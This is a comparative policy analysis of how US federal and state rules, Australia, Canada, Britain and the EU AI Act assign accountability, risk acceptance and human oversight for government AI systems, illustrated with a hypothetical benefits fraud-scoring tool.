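The Chief AI Officer must report a waiver to OMB within 30 days, certify each year that it is still valid, and reassess it if conditions change significantly. The agency must publish a summary of its active determinations and waivers with its reasons, or state publicly that it has none. FedScoop found 20 of the 2025 compliance plans. Seventeen of them dealt with waivers, but no agency confirmed having granted one. Only four agencies said they had found no use case that needed one.

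Few waivers could mean that agencies follow the rules, but an agency can avoid the required practices more easily if an official decides that a use case isn't high-impact. That official needn't be the Chief AI Officer, who can reverse the decision but only after reviewing it. Anyone checking an agency's use of exemptions therefore needs to read these determinations as well as its waivers.

### After the signature

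The risk acceptance records a decision made at one point in time. OMB also requires "human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases", but it doesn't require agencies to name an overseer for each system.

Suppose the claims director signs in March and leaves in June. In September the vendor retrains the model, and flags rise from 2,000 a month to 5,000. The change may well require a new assessment, but somebody has to notice it first. The caseworkers see longer queues, the new director has never signed anything, and the Chief AI Officer may have hundreds of other systems to track. Each could reasonably assume someone else is dealing with the problem. OMB expects agencies to update impact assessments but doesn't specify whether an update needs a new signature or whether a new director must also accept the risk.

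There is a case for not requiring agencies to name one permanent overseer for each AI use. A system that matches faces at many airports may need a supervisor on every shift, and a hospital may already have a clinical safety team that can monitor a diagnostic tool. Under such a requirement, agencies could name someone who is not in a position to act. There is also a practical case for letting Chief AI Officers delegate risk acceptance, since an officer who had to sign for every system in a large department would know little about most of them and might approve them in batches.

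As with the NIST and GAO frameworks, these reasons support flexibility in how an agency organises the work, but they don't support leaving the role out of the file. An agency could record a shift rota where no single person fits, and require a new risk acceptance whenever the owner changes. This would have given the caseworkers at the benefits agency somebody to call in September.

Under its own policy, the U.S. Department of Transportation has its Chief Data and Artificial Intelligence Officer approve new and high-impact use cases, with the privacy, legal and security offices, instead of leaving approval to programme officials. The policy treats the Federal Aviation Administration, which has independent statutory powers, separately. Each part of the department must designate a person or office with authority to ensure that it complies, and its lawyers must review AI before deployment.

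The policy also calls for human oversight in every phase of the lifecycle. If staff use AI for a final departmental action document, a "qualified and responsible employee" must review and validate the results. This rule comes closer to requiring a named person than OMB's wording does, but it applies to the document rather than to the AI use case. The compliance contact covers a whole part of the department, so a use case can still lack its own overseer.

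### What changed from the 2024 rules

M-25-21 replaced *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), a memorandum known as M-24-10 that OMB issued under President Biden. The earlier memorandum also required a Chief AI Officer, a governance board chaired at Deputy Secretary level, impact assessments and independent review. It divided the riskiest uses into "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI, which OMB later combined as high-impact AI. M-25-21 kept the rule that only the Chief AI Officer can grant a waiver, and the two grounds for granting one.

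| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting the presumption | Chief AI Officer only, with a documented risk assessment | An appropriate official, who notifies the Chief AI Officer in writing |
| Personal signature accepting the risk | None | One for each high-impact use case |
| Independent check before launch | Confirms that the system works and that benefits outweigh risks | Identifies concerns and gaps in the impact assessment |
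| Human review after launch | At least yearly, with someone outside development and operation | Periodic, where feasible |
| Operator training | Covers automation bias | Covers reading the output and managing risks |
| Governance board meetings | At least two a year | No minimum |
| People affected | Notice of adverse decisions and, where practicable, an opt-out for rights-impacting AI | Human review, appeals and feedback, but no general duty of notice or opt-out |
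| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt under conditions |

M-25-21 improves accountability by requiring the person who accepts the fraud tool's risks to sign its impact assessment. M-24-10 made the Chief AI Officer responsible for managing AI risk across the agency, but a complete impact assessment didn't have to identify who had judged the tool's risks tolerable.

Most of the other changes weaken later checks. The yearly review in M-24-10 would have brought in someone from outside the claims programme even if nobody had noticed a problem. Agencies also had to notify people of certain decisions, and Young gave a transaction deemed fraudulent as an example. A claimant who doesn't know that AI flagged the claim can still appeal, but has little reason to question the tool. Losing the opt-out matters less here, because M-24-10 already exempted AI used solely to detect fraud.

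M-24-10 also required agencies to identify decisions that AI must not make without additional human oversight. For the fraud tool, the agency would have had to consider whether a high score could stop a payment by itself. M-25-21 requires suitable oversight but does not require agencies to identify such decisions.

### Homeland Security's waiver power

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has gone further than OMB on waivers. DHS revised its AI directive, 139-08, in September 2026. Its Chief AI Officer can now waive any requirement in the directive, including its prohibitions, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026). One prohibition bars improper large-scale surveillance or tracking of individuals and predictions of their future behaviour.

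Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." He objected that the Chief AI Officer could waive a prohibition without independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, notice to Congress or the public, or an expiry date. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted that a waiver must be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy. She still considered the waiver a large loophole because a capable official could explain away a conflict with other policies.

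In September, Immigration and Customs Enforcement, part of DHS, awarded a US$125 million contract for services that would let it monitor a million people and identify potentially criminal behaviour before it happens. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's use of AI remained subject to governance, documentation and reporting requirements, and that its information office would check any AI in the contract against the directive. FedScoop reported no case of the Chief AI Officer using the new power to lift a prohibition.

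The requirement to follow government-wide policy partly limits the power. If DHS waived testing for a high-impact system, M-25-21 would still require a risk assessment, a report to OMB, yearly certification and a public summary. But M-25-21 doesn't list prohibited uses. DHS set its own prohibitions, so OMB's conditions for waiving a required practice don't automatically apply when DHS waives one of those prohibitions. Bowman's objection is strongest for these waivers. DHS could address much of it by requiring its privacy and civil rights offices to review each one and by setting an end date.

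The revision also changed the chief privacy officer's duty from ensuring that AI "does not erode" privacy protections to ensuring that it "complies" with them. The older duty gave the officer firmer grounds to oppose a system that was lawful but reduced people's privacy.

### National security systems

M-25-21 doesn't cover AI used as a component of a national security system, such as one for intelligence or military command. OMB also exempts the intelligence agencies from its required practices for high-impact AI but encourages them to follow those practices.

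The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a presidential memorandum issued in June, now sets the policy for these systems. It holds commanders, directors and agency heads accountable for respecting civil liberties and privacy law in the use of AI, but doesn't require a named owner or overseer for each system. It rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 national security memorandum and associated guidance. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) had listed prohibited uses.

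The White House gave OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems 90 days, until early September 2026, to issue a governance policy for these systems. The policy should match the rules for other federal AI, including M-25-21, as far as "appropriate". It could therefore require a signed risk acceptance for each use without requiring anyone to monitor the system afterwards.

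## How do Australia, Canada, Britain and US states assign responsibility for each system?

OMB requires an official to sign for a high-impact system before launch, but it doesn't require a named person to answer for the system afterwards. Australia is introducing a requirement for such a person for AI uses above a low threshold of risk. Canada makes a senior official responsible and requires approval from more senior officials as the stakes rise. Britain relies on a public record of each tool, and several US states have a central office set standards or review systems.

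### Australia's accountable officials and use case owners

Version 2.0 of Australia's policy for the responsible use of AI in government took effect on 15 December 2025. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) oversees the policy across the federal government. According to the DTA's *Implementation* (2025), the policy binds departments and other bodies that are legally part of the Commonwealth, and encourages government corporations to follow it. Defence and the intelligence agencies may adopt parts of it voluntarily.

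Version 1.1 of Australia's government AI policy, from September 2024, required each agency to designate an accountable official. But under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountable officials*, that person did not have to answer for the agency's individual AI uses. Version 2.0 keeps the role and adds an "accountable use case owner" for each use case the policy covers.

The accountable official is responsible for how the agency carries out the policy as a whole. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's (DTA) *Standard for accountability*, this official notifies the DTA of high-risk uses, responds to its requests for information and keeps up with changes in the rules. An agency can appoint one person, the chair of a committee or several officials. Appointees should have enough authority to have the policy carried out, and they can come from business or policy areas as well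 as IT.

The owner is responsible for one use case. The owner must register it with the accountable official, conduct an impact assessment, monitor the system and recheck the assessment when required. The DTA also recommends, but does not require, that the owner keep records of decisions and changes that would help an auditor.

At the benefits agency, the chief information officer could be the accountable official, and the claims director could own the fraud tool. If the number of flags rose sharply after the vendor retrained the model, the director would already have a duty to investigate. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* advises agencies to watch for changes made by vendors as well as their own, and suggests using contracts to obtain information about updates.

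The DTA's requirements for owners are weakest on authority. The DTA asks owners to know the policy and to have, or be able to get, the skills to identify risks. It sets no minimum rank and doesn't mention control over the budget or power to switch the system off, so an agency could name a junior analyst as the owner.

The rules for high-risk uses partly compensate for this. A board or senior executive must govern the use case, and the agency must review it at least every 12 months. The agency must also report the use case to the DTA once it decides to deploy, but the DTA doesn't intend these reports to stop deployment.

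### Which uses need an owner?

A use case is in scope if it meets any one of five criteria, which the Digital Transformation Agency sets out in an appendix to the policy:

- its use, misuse or failure could cause more than insignificant harm
- it will materially influence administrative decisions
- the public could interact with it, or feel significant effects from it, without human review
- its designers intend it to use personal, sensitive or security-classified information
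- the DTA has declared it an elevated risk

The fraud tool meets at least the first, second and fourth. A grammar checker in office software usually meets none, so it needs no owner. Agencies can also run early experiments without applying the policy if the experiments do not commit them to anything, risk harming anyone or create new privacy or security risks.

General-purpose assistants such as Microsoft Copilot are harder to classify because staff use them for many tasks. The agency can treat the whole product as one use case and apply the rules for its riskiest use, or register each use separately with its own owner. A single entry is easier to maintain, but its owner may not know that one office has started using the assistant to summarise benefit appeals. Separate entries work better once a use influences decisions about people.

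### The Australian register

Each agency must keep an internal register with at least thirteen fields, plus two more for high-risk uses. The fraud tool's entry might look like this:

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Claims fraud scoring |
| Reference number | AI-014 |
| Description, objective and product | Scores claims so that caseworkers can review likely fraud; vendor's scoring product |
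| Technology type | Machine learning |
| Lifecycle stage (Discover, Operate or Retire) | Operate |
| Use of the government's AI technical standard | Partially applied |
| Domain | Compliance and fraud detection |
| Usage pattern | Decision making and administrative action |
| Accountable use case owner | Claims director's name and email address |
| Why it is in scope | Influences administrative decisions; uses personal data |
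| Risk before safeguards | High |
| Risk after safeguards | Medium |
| Impact assessment last updated | 2 November 2026 |
| Last review (high-risk only) | 2 November 2026 |
| Next review (high-risk only) | 1 November 2027 |

The agency must send the register to the DTA every six months, starting when it creates the register. This gives the DTA a list of owners and risk ratings, but the DTA doesn't require agencies to publish it. The public instead gets a transparency statement about the agency's general approach to AI, which the agency must review at least once a year.

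### Splitting, delegating and moving accountability

The DTA lets agencies split an owner's accountability between roles, and recommends that they consider sharing it between business and technology staff. This makes sense for the fraud tool, because the claims director knows the programme and the head of IT knows the software. However, when flags jump to 5,000, the director may think the model has a technical fault while the head of IT thinks fraud has increased. The register's minimum fields include the owner's name but not each person's duties, so an agency that splits the role should record those duties and who decides when those people disagree.

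Owners can also delegate their "actions" to other suitable staff. The DTA doesn't say they can delegate accountability, so presumably the claims director can have an analyst prepare the monthly figures but remains accountable for what they show.

The accountable person can change over a system's lifecycle. An IT manager might own the tool while the agency is testing it, the claims director while caseworkers are using it, and a records manager after it closes. Agencies must update the register when the owner changes, but the minimum fields don't include each owner's start and end dates. The DTA's six-monthly copies could also miss someone who took over in February and left in May, after the January copy and before the July one. An auditor investigating a decision from April needs that person's name, so the agency should keep old entries instead of overwriting them.

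### When the Australian duties bind

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Strategy and oversight* gives agencies until 15 December 2026, 12 months from the policy's start, to appoint owners and create a register.

| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Accountable official and transparency statement | Already in force |
| Strategic position on adopting AI | 15 June 2026 |
| Owners and internal register | 15 December 2026 |
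| Start assessing new use cases | 15 December 2026 |
| Identify existing use cases in scope and apply the policy to them | 30 April 2027 |

Transparency statements from early in the transition show how agencies planned to comply. The Department of Social Services, one of the two departments behind Robodebt, updated its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement* in January 2026. The statement named the chief information officer as accountable official but listed use case owners and the register as "in development", due 1 December. The department reported that it didn't use AI for administrative decisions or fraud detection, and that staff mainly used it for tasks such as summarising documents. Its AI committee, under the chief operating officer, approves use cases. The department will need to make clear what the committee is responsible for and what each use case owner does.

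According to its transparency statement, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency already assigns an owner to each IT system and an executive sponsor to each AI use case. The two are jointly responsible for safe implementation and monitoring, and the sponsor has authority that the system owner might lack. The National Indigenous Australians Agency also makes its chief information officer the accountable official. Three statements can't show what most agencies do, and because they describe plans, they aren't evidence that an owner has ever stopped a system.

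### Canada's assistant deputy ministers

Canada's main rule is the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which covers new systems from April 2020. It applies to technology that makes or helps make administrative decisions, whether or not the technology is AI. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* puts about 97 federal institutions under the directive but notes that some, including the Canada Revenue Agency, are exempt by law.

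The guide's examples of systems in scope include tools that estimate the probability of fraud and tools that match data from several sources for an officer. The directive could therefore cover a rules-based system like Robodebt, which OMB's memorandum would not, but it excludes systems that only automate calculations or follow rules set in legislation without replacing judgment. A department that wrongly believed its formula only automated a calculation might not apply the directive, so departments need legal advice on their formulas before deciding whether it applies.

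In Canada, the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme that uses the system is responsible for it. This senior civil servant typically reports to the deputy minister, the department's top official. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as amended in 2023, the assistant deputy minister's duties include the impact assessment, public notice, bias testing, monitoring, staff training and information about appeals. The department's head could give these duties to "any other person".

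Canada amended its Directive on Automated Decision-Making again on 24 June 2025, partly to strengthen senior-level accountability, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The government's 2024 draft of the amendments, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, replaced "any other person" with "any other senior official". It also required the responsible official to approve the impact assessment and to document complaints and cases in which staff overrode the system.

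### Scoring a system in Canada

The official must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that gives each system a score and one of four impact levels. Departments should complete it at the start of the design phase and again before launch, when they must publish the final results. The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation.

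The risk questions produce a raw score of up to 169. Questions about data can contribute up to 55 points and questions about the decision's impact up to 52. The rest come from questions about the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. The mitigation questions, on matters such as consultation, audit trails and privacy, are worth up to 77 points.

If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, which takes 62 points or more, the tool deducts 15% from its raw score. Otherwise, the final score equals the raw score. The final score as a percentage of 169 determines the impact level. Level I (little or no impact) starts at 0%, Level II (moderate) at 26%, Level III (high) at 51% and Level IV (very high) at 76%.

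The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning model that helps manage employment insurance work list a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The department probably used an earlier version of the questionnaire, for which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat set maximum scores of 126 and 46. On that scale, the department earned 63% of the mitigation points and got no deduction. The model's final score of 30 was 24% of the maximum, which put it at Level I. Three more points would have put it at Level II and made peer review mandatory.

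The deduction can matter more than those three points. A raw score of 90 on the current scale would put the benefits agency's fraud tool at 53%, or Level III. If the agency also earned 62 mitigation points, the score would fall to 76.5 (45%), or Level II. The same deduction would move any system with a raw score from 86 to 99 from Level III to Level II.

The 2024 draft shows what is at stake in a change of level:

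| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Human role | System can decide; people check quality and can override it | Same as Level I | A person makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Training | General, for each role | General, for each role | Recurring, with technical content | Recurring, with technical content |
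| Approval to operate | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

The 2023 text had the same approval ranks for Levels III and IV but required no approval for Levels I and II. The adopted amendments number some clauses differently from the draft, so a department should check the final text before relying on the details. Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers, so elected politicians must approve the systems with the greatest impact. OMB, by contrast, lets officials at the "lowest appropriate level" accept the risk.

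At Level II, the fraud tool could stop payments without a caseworker's decision, and the assistant deputy minister could approve the tool without going to the head of the department. It would be safer to let mitigation lower the score without removing the requirement for a human decision. Rewarding mitigation is reasonable because audit trails and an accessible appeal process reduce harm, but a claimant who loses rent money can't easily undo the effects, however well the agency consulted beforehand.

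Scores can also be too low because a department must select the lowest-scoring option when it doesn't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but it can understate risk. A department that doesn't know whether its vendor's model keeps learning would get a lower risk score than one that knows it does. A reviewer should therefore first check the questions the department couldn't answer.

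### Review, pilots and exceptions in Canada

The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* confirms that systems at Levels II, III and IV need peer review. Reviewers can come from other government bodies, universities, research groups or contractors, and the department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before launch. This is stricter than OMB's rule, which requires neither outside experts nor publication. However, the department chooses the reviewers and may pay them.

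Canada also has no general exemption for pilots, so the directive applies if a trial contributes to decisions about real people. A significant change, such as using the system for a new group of people, requires a new assessment. Retraining a model requires one only if it significantly affects how the system works. For the fraud tool, a jump from 2,000 to 5,000 flags after retraining would be good evidence of such an effect.

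A department that wants an exception needs approval from its assistant deputy minister and chief information officer, and must then apply to a government-wide review board. A US Chief AI Officer can grant a waiver within the agency and report it to OMB afterwards.

Canadian departments publish their assessments on a central website, including one from November 2025 for a system that helps assess applications to extend study permits. Canada also released an early version of a public AI register in 2025. Officials assembled it from sources including impact assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and access-to-information requests, which suggests that the government did not already have a complete list.

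### Britain's senior responsible owners and public records

British government projects normally have a senior responsible owner, one person who is accountable for meeting the project's objectives. On the largest projects, the government publishes the owner's appointment letter, and a parliamentary committee can question the owner directly. The role predates AI. It is tied to a project, so if the system stays in use after the project closes, the department has to make someone else responsible for it.

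The Government Digital Service's *AI Playbook for the UK Government* (February 2025) sets out ten principles for civil servants, including meaningful human control at the right stages and management of the full AI lifecycle. The Playbook is guidance, and departments decide how to apply it.

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard has more force because it requires central government bodies to publish a record of each tool that interacts directly with the public or significantly influences decisions affecting it. According to Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, each record has a plain-language summary and a more detailed part for experts. The detailed part identifies the senior responsible owner, usually by job title.

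The UK government introduced the requirement gradually. Its *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* refers to an announcement in February 2024, and its *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* followed in December 2024. This may explain why *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government*, by Hess-Rheingans, Hart and colleagues, dates the mandate to 2024, while *Designing transparency for government AI*, a post on the OECD's AI policy blog, dates it to 2025.

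In its March 2025 report *Use of AI in Government*, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records as of January and warned that slow progress on transparency was putting public trust at risk. The government then promised that by the end of 2025 it would publish a record of every in-scope tool departments had identified by March 2025. It met this commitment, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, and the number of published records had reached 125 by April 2026.

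This is a substantial improvement, but the total doesn't show how many tools are missing. The commitment covered only tools that departments had identified, and it excluded public bodies attached to those departments. It would not have covered a benefits agency run as a separate body, although the standard covers many such bodies.

Departments can also withhold information that would harm law enforcement or help people to game a system. The fraud tool's scoring details are an obvious example, since fraudsters could use a list of the facts that raise a score. The department could still publish the owner's job title, because it would not help fraudsters.

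### US state laws

Three of the laws that US states have passed on their own use of AI assign duties to a central body or to the agency using the system, but do not require a publicly named owner for each system.

Kentucky's Senate Bill 4 (2025) sets up an AI governance committee in the Commonwealth Office of Technology, the state's IT department. The committee develops standards and maintains a central registry of generative and high-risk AI systems. Agencies must disclose when they use these systems to make decisions about people or businesses.

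Texas focuses on systems that make consequential decisions by themselves or are a controlling factor in them. Senate Bill 1964 (2025) directs the state's Department of Information Resources to set minimum standards for these systems. The standards require agencies to assess risks and performance, including security risks, before deployment and after a material change. The benefits agency would have to decide whether its fraud score is a controlling factor, which raises the same difficulty as OMB's "principal basis" test. The score probably is a controlling factor if caseworkers nearly always follow it.

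A 2023 Connecticut law assigns review of the state's AI systems to an office outside the agencies that use them. The Department of Administrative Services assesses the systems for unlawful discrimination and compiles a public inventory of them. The inventory lists each system's vendor, its uses and whether it underwent an impact assessment before launch.

A central reviewer isn't under the same pressure to catch fraud as the claims director. It can also compare systems across agencies and notice when two have bought the same faulty product. But a central office won't see that one district's fraud flags doubled last week, and it may not have the authority to pause that district's reviews. A state that relies on central review still needs someone inside the agency to run the system and act on the reviewer's findings.

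### Who is named, at what rank, and who can see it?

| | Who is named | Rank | Who can see the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | An owner for each in-scope use case, plus an official for the agency | No minimum for owners; a board or senior executive governs high-risk uses | The agency and the DTA |
| Canada | The assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme | Assistant deputy minister or another senior official; approval can rise to ministers | The public, through the published assessment |
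| United Kingdom | A senior responsible owner | Senior, with no fixed grade | The public, usually as a job title |
| Kentucky, Texas and Connecticut | A central body or the agency using the system | Not set for each system | The public can identify the body, but not necessarily an individual |

Canada's approach is the most useful to a claimant. The government's questionnaire has a field for the assistant deputy minister's name, and departments must publish the results. A claimant whose payment stops could find out who is responsible for the system as well as who handled the claim. That official is also senior enough to change the system, but may be responsible for many systems and know little about any of them.

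An Australian owner can be much closer to the system, and so more likely to notice a fault. But a claimant can't look the owner up, and the owner may have to persuade someone more senior before anything changes. Australia could reduce both problems by setting a minimum rank for owners of high-risk uses and publishing their job titles.

Agencies have good reasons not to publish every official's name, since people angry about a decision may harass the official and names go out of date when staff move. A job title is enough for a claimant who wants to complain about the fraud tool. An auditor also needs to know who held the job when the agency made the decision, and can find this in an internal register if the agency keeps old entries.

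## What does the EU AI Act require of public bodies?

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, divides duties between an AI system's supplier and the agency that uses it, whereas Australia, Canada and Britain place them mainly on the agency. The provider, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it. The deployer, which uses the system, must choose those people and make sure they have the necessary skills and authority. Public bodies must also assess the system's effects on people's rights and register their use of it. Most of these duties don't apply yet, because an amendment in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028.

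In the benefits example, the vendor is the provider and the agency is the deployer. An agency that builds its own tool is both. An agency also becomes a provider if it turns an ordinary product into a high-risk system, for instance by using a general-purpose assistant to score benefit claims. The July amendment, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), requires the original supplier to help in such cases by sharing documentation, known failure modes and technical access. The supplier does not have to help if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. An agency that ignored that condition might have to write the technical file alone.

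### Which public uses are high-risk?

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including AI that public authorities use to evaluate who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It also lists uses in policing, migration, education, employment and the courts. AI in regulated products such as medical devices can also be high-risk. The Act doesn't cover systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes.

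The fraud tool is very likely high-risk, because a flag can lead the agency to stop a benefit. Its vendor probably can't rely on Article 6(3), which exempts systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only perform a preparatory task. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, and scoring how likely a claimant is to be committing fraud is probably profiling.

Having a caseworker check every flag wouldn't change this. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The Act probably wouldn't cover Robodebt, because it defines AI as a system that infers how to generate its outputs, and Robodebt only applied written rules.

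### What an overseer must be able to do

The provider's main duty on oversight is in the European Commission's online text of *Article 14*. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do the following:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias
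- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The fraud tool's vendor might build in a control that suspends scoring, and instruct the agency to check each week whether flags are concentrated in one district. The vendor would also have to work out what a safe state is when the tool stops. If every payment waits for a score, stopping the tool would delay all 40,000 claims, so the software should let payments continue without a score.

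Unlike NIST's framework, the Act doesn't separate operators from overseers. An agency could therefore assign oversight only to its caseworkers and leave nobody watching the system as a whole.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as identifying people by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. A public hospital using such a system to find a missing patient would need two such staff to confirm the match before anyone approached the person.

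The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This is a large exception, because police and border agencies are among the most likely users of such systems and a false match can lead to an arrest. A police force would need a law that supports the exception before relying on it.

### Assigning the overseers

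The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act doesn't define these terms. For the fraud tool, competence would include knowing the benefit rules and what a score means, and authority might mean that a caseworker can clear a flag without asking a manager. Support includes enough time to check each claim. If a proper check takes 15 minutes but the agency expects 60 checks in an eight-hour day, caseworkers have only eight minutes for each claim.

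The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform both the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator that enforces the Act). Like OMB's rules on stopping a system, the Act places this duty on the organisation, so the agency still has to decide which official can order the suspension. Each member state decides how far its regulators can fine public bodies.

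Claimants would know more than under the current US rules. The agency must inform people when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them, whereas OMB dropped its general notice requirement in 2025. Under Article 86, a claimant who loses a benefit partly because of the tool's output can also ask the agency to explain the tool's role in the decision.

The Act doesn't require the agency to name an accountable owner or to have an official sign a risk acceptance.

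### Who holds which record?

| Record | Who prepares it | Who keeps it, and for how long |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Vendor | Vendor, for 10 years |
| Signed declaration that the tool complies with the Act | Vendor | Vendor, for 10 years; public copy in the EU database |
| Instructions for use | Vendor | Agency receives them; no set period |
| Logs | The tool, automatically | Whoever controls them, for at least six months |
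| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Agency | Agency, no set period; the regulator receives the results |
| Database entries | Vendor and agency, one each | Public EU database |

The vendor must prepare the technical documentation before putting the tool on the market, and must keep that documentation up to date. The European Commission's text of *Annex IV* starts with the system's purpose, provider and version. The documentation must also cover the tool's design, training data and tests, and include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. *Annex IV*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also requires an assessment of the oversight measures that Article 14 calls for. For instance, the vendor would have to explain how caseworkers can tell what a score of 90 means.

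The agency gets the instructions for use, which describe the tool's accuracy, known risks and oversight measures, but it doesn't automatically receive this file. If an appeal body asks how the vendor tested the tool on people with irregular earnings, the answer may be in a document that only the vendor and the regulators can open, unless the agency's contract gives it access, as GAO recommends.

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, including events that help to identify risks and monitor its operation. But the agency only has to keep the logs it controls, and if the tool runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor may hold all of them. For remote biometric identification, the log must identify the people who verified a match. The Act has no equivalent rule for the fraud tool, so the tool's log could include a claim's score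 but not which caseworker acted on it.

The Act requires agencies to keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", of at least six months. Six months can be too short in a benefits system, because a claimant who loses a payment in January and appeals in October could find that the log no longer exists. The agency should therefore keep logs at least until the last possible appeal is over, as far as data protection law allows. The 10-year period for technical documentation starts when the system goes on the market or into service, so a vendor could discard the file while an agency is still using an old tool.

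Nobody outside the vendor has to check the fraud tool's compliance before launch. Of the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can need an assessment by an outside body. For the other uses, the vendor does the assessment itself, then signs the declaration.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

*Article 27*, as published by the European Commission, requires deployers that are public bodies, or private organisations providing public services, to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. The assessment must describe how, for how long and how often the deployer will use the system, whom it may affect and what harm it could cause them. It must also describe the human oversight and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

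The benefits agency would have to consider what happens to the people affected by its 1,720 wrong flags a month. They could be unable to pay rent if their payments stop during a review, but may only be asked for more documents if payments continue. The agency must update the assessment when the facts change.

The assessment is a weaker check than Canada's. The agency must notify the market surveillance authority of the results, but it doesn't need the authority's approval, and no independent reviewer has to read the assessment. In similar cases, the agency may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. A provider that knows its model well may still know little about how the agency treats people it suspects of fraud.

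### Registration in the EU database

Article 49 requires both the provider and a public deployer to register. For a fraud-detection tool, for example, the vendor registers the tool, and the agency then selects it and registers its own use. The agency must not use the tool if it finds that the vendor hasn't registered it.

The agency's entry is short. According to the European Commission's text of *Annex VIII*, it contains the following:

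- the agency's contact details
- the name and contact details of the person who submits the entry
- a link to the vendor's entry
- summaries of the fundamental rights impact assessment and any data protection impact assessment

Anyone can read the EU database of high-risk AI systems, except for the section on systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. Only the Commission and certain national authorities can see that section. Its entries omit the summaries of the impact assessments, so even those authorities would have to request them. Critical infrastructure systems go into national registers instead of the EU database.

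The person who submits the agency's entry needs legal authority to represent the agency, but doesn't have to be the overseer or know much about the tool. The vendor's declaration of conformity names the person who signed it, so a claimant could look up that person but not who oversees the tool at the agency.

### When the duties start

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, three days after its publication, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains. Most high-risk duties had been due to start less than a week later, on 2 August. The European Parliament and Council of the EU said they delayed these duties mainly because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

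| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses; duty on staff AI literacy |
| 2 August 2026 | Most rules outside the postponed sections |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including benefits and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

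If a system is on the market or in service before its start date under the Act, the Act applies to it only if its design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The Omnibus kept that deadline. Its recitals, which guide how courts read the law, extend the grace period to later copies of the same model if the design stays the same.

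If a vendor first sells its fraud tool in November 2027 and an agency buys it in 2029, the grace period could let the agency use the tool until August 2030 without assigning an overseer or assessing the tool's effects on fundamental rights. Data protection law would still apply. A significant change in the tool's design would end the grace period, but the Act doesn't define such a change, so the vendor and the regulator may disagree about whether retraining the model counts.

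It is less clear when the duty to register begins. The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but the registration duty is in Article 49, which is in Section 5. Read literally, Article 49 has applied since August 2026. However, the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Section 1, so there is arguably nothing to register until December 2027. The database also doesn't look ready. In August, a trial site run by the European Commission listed 22 deployments that appear to be test data, including "VisionAI 3000" from a deployer called "TestPTS".

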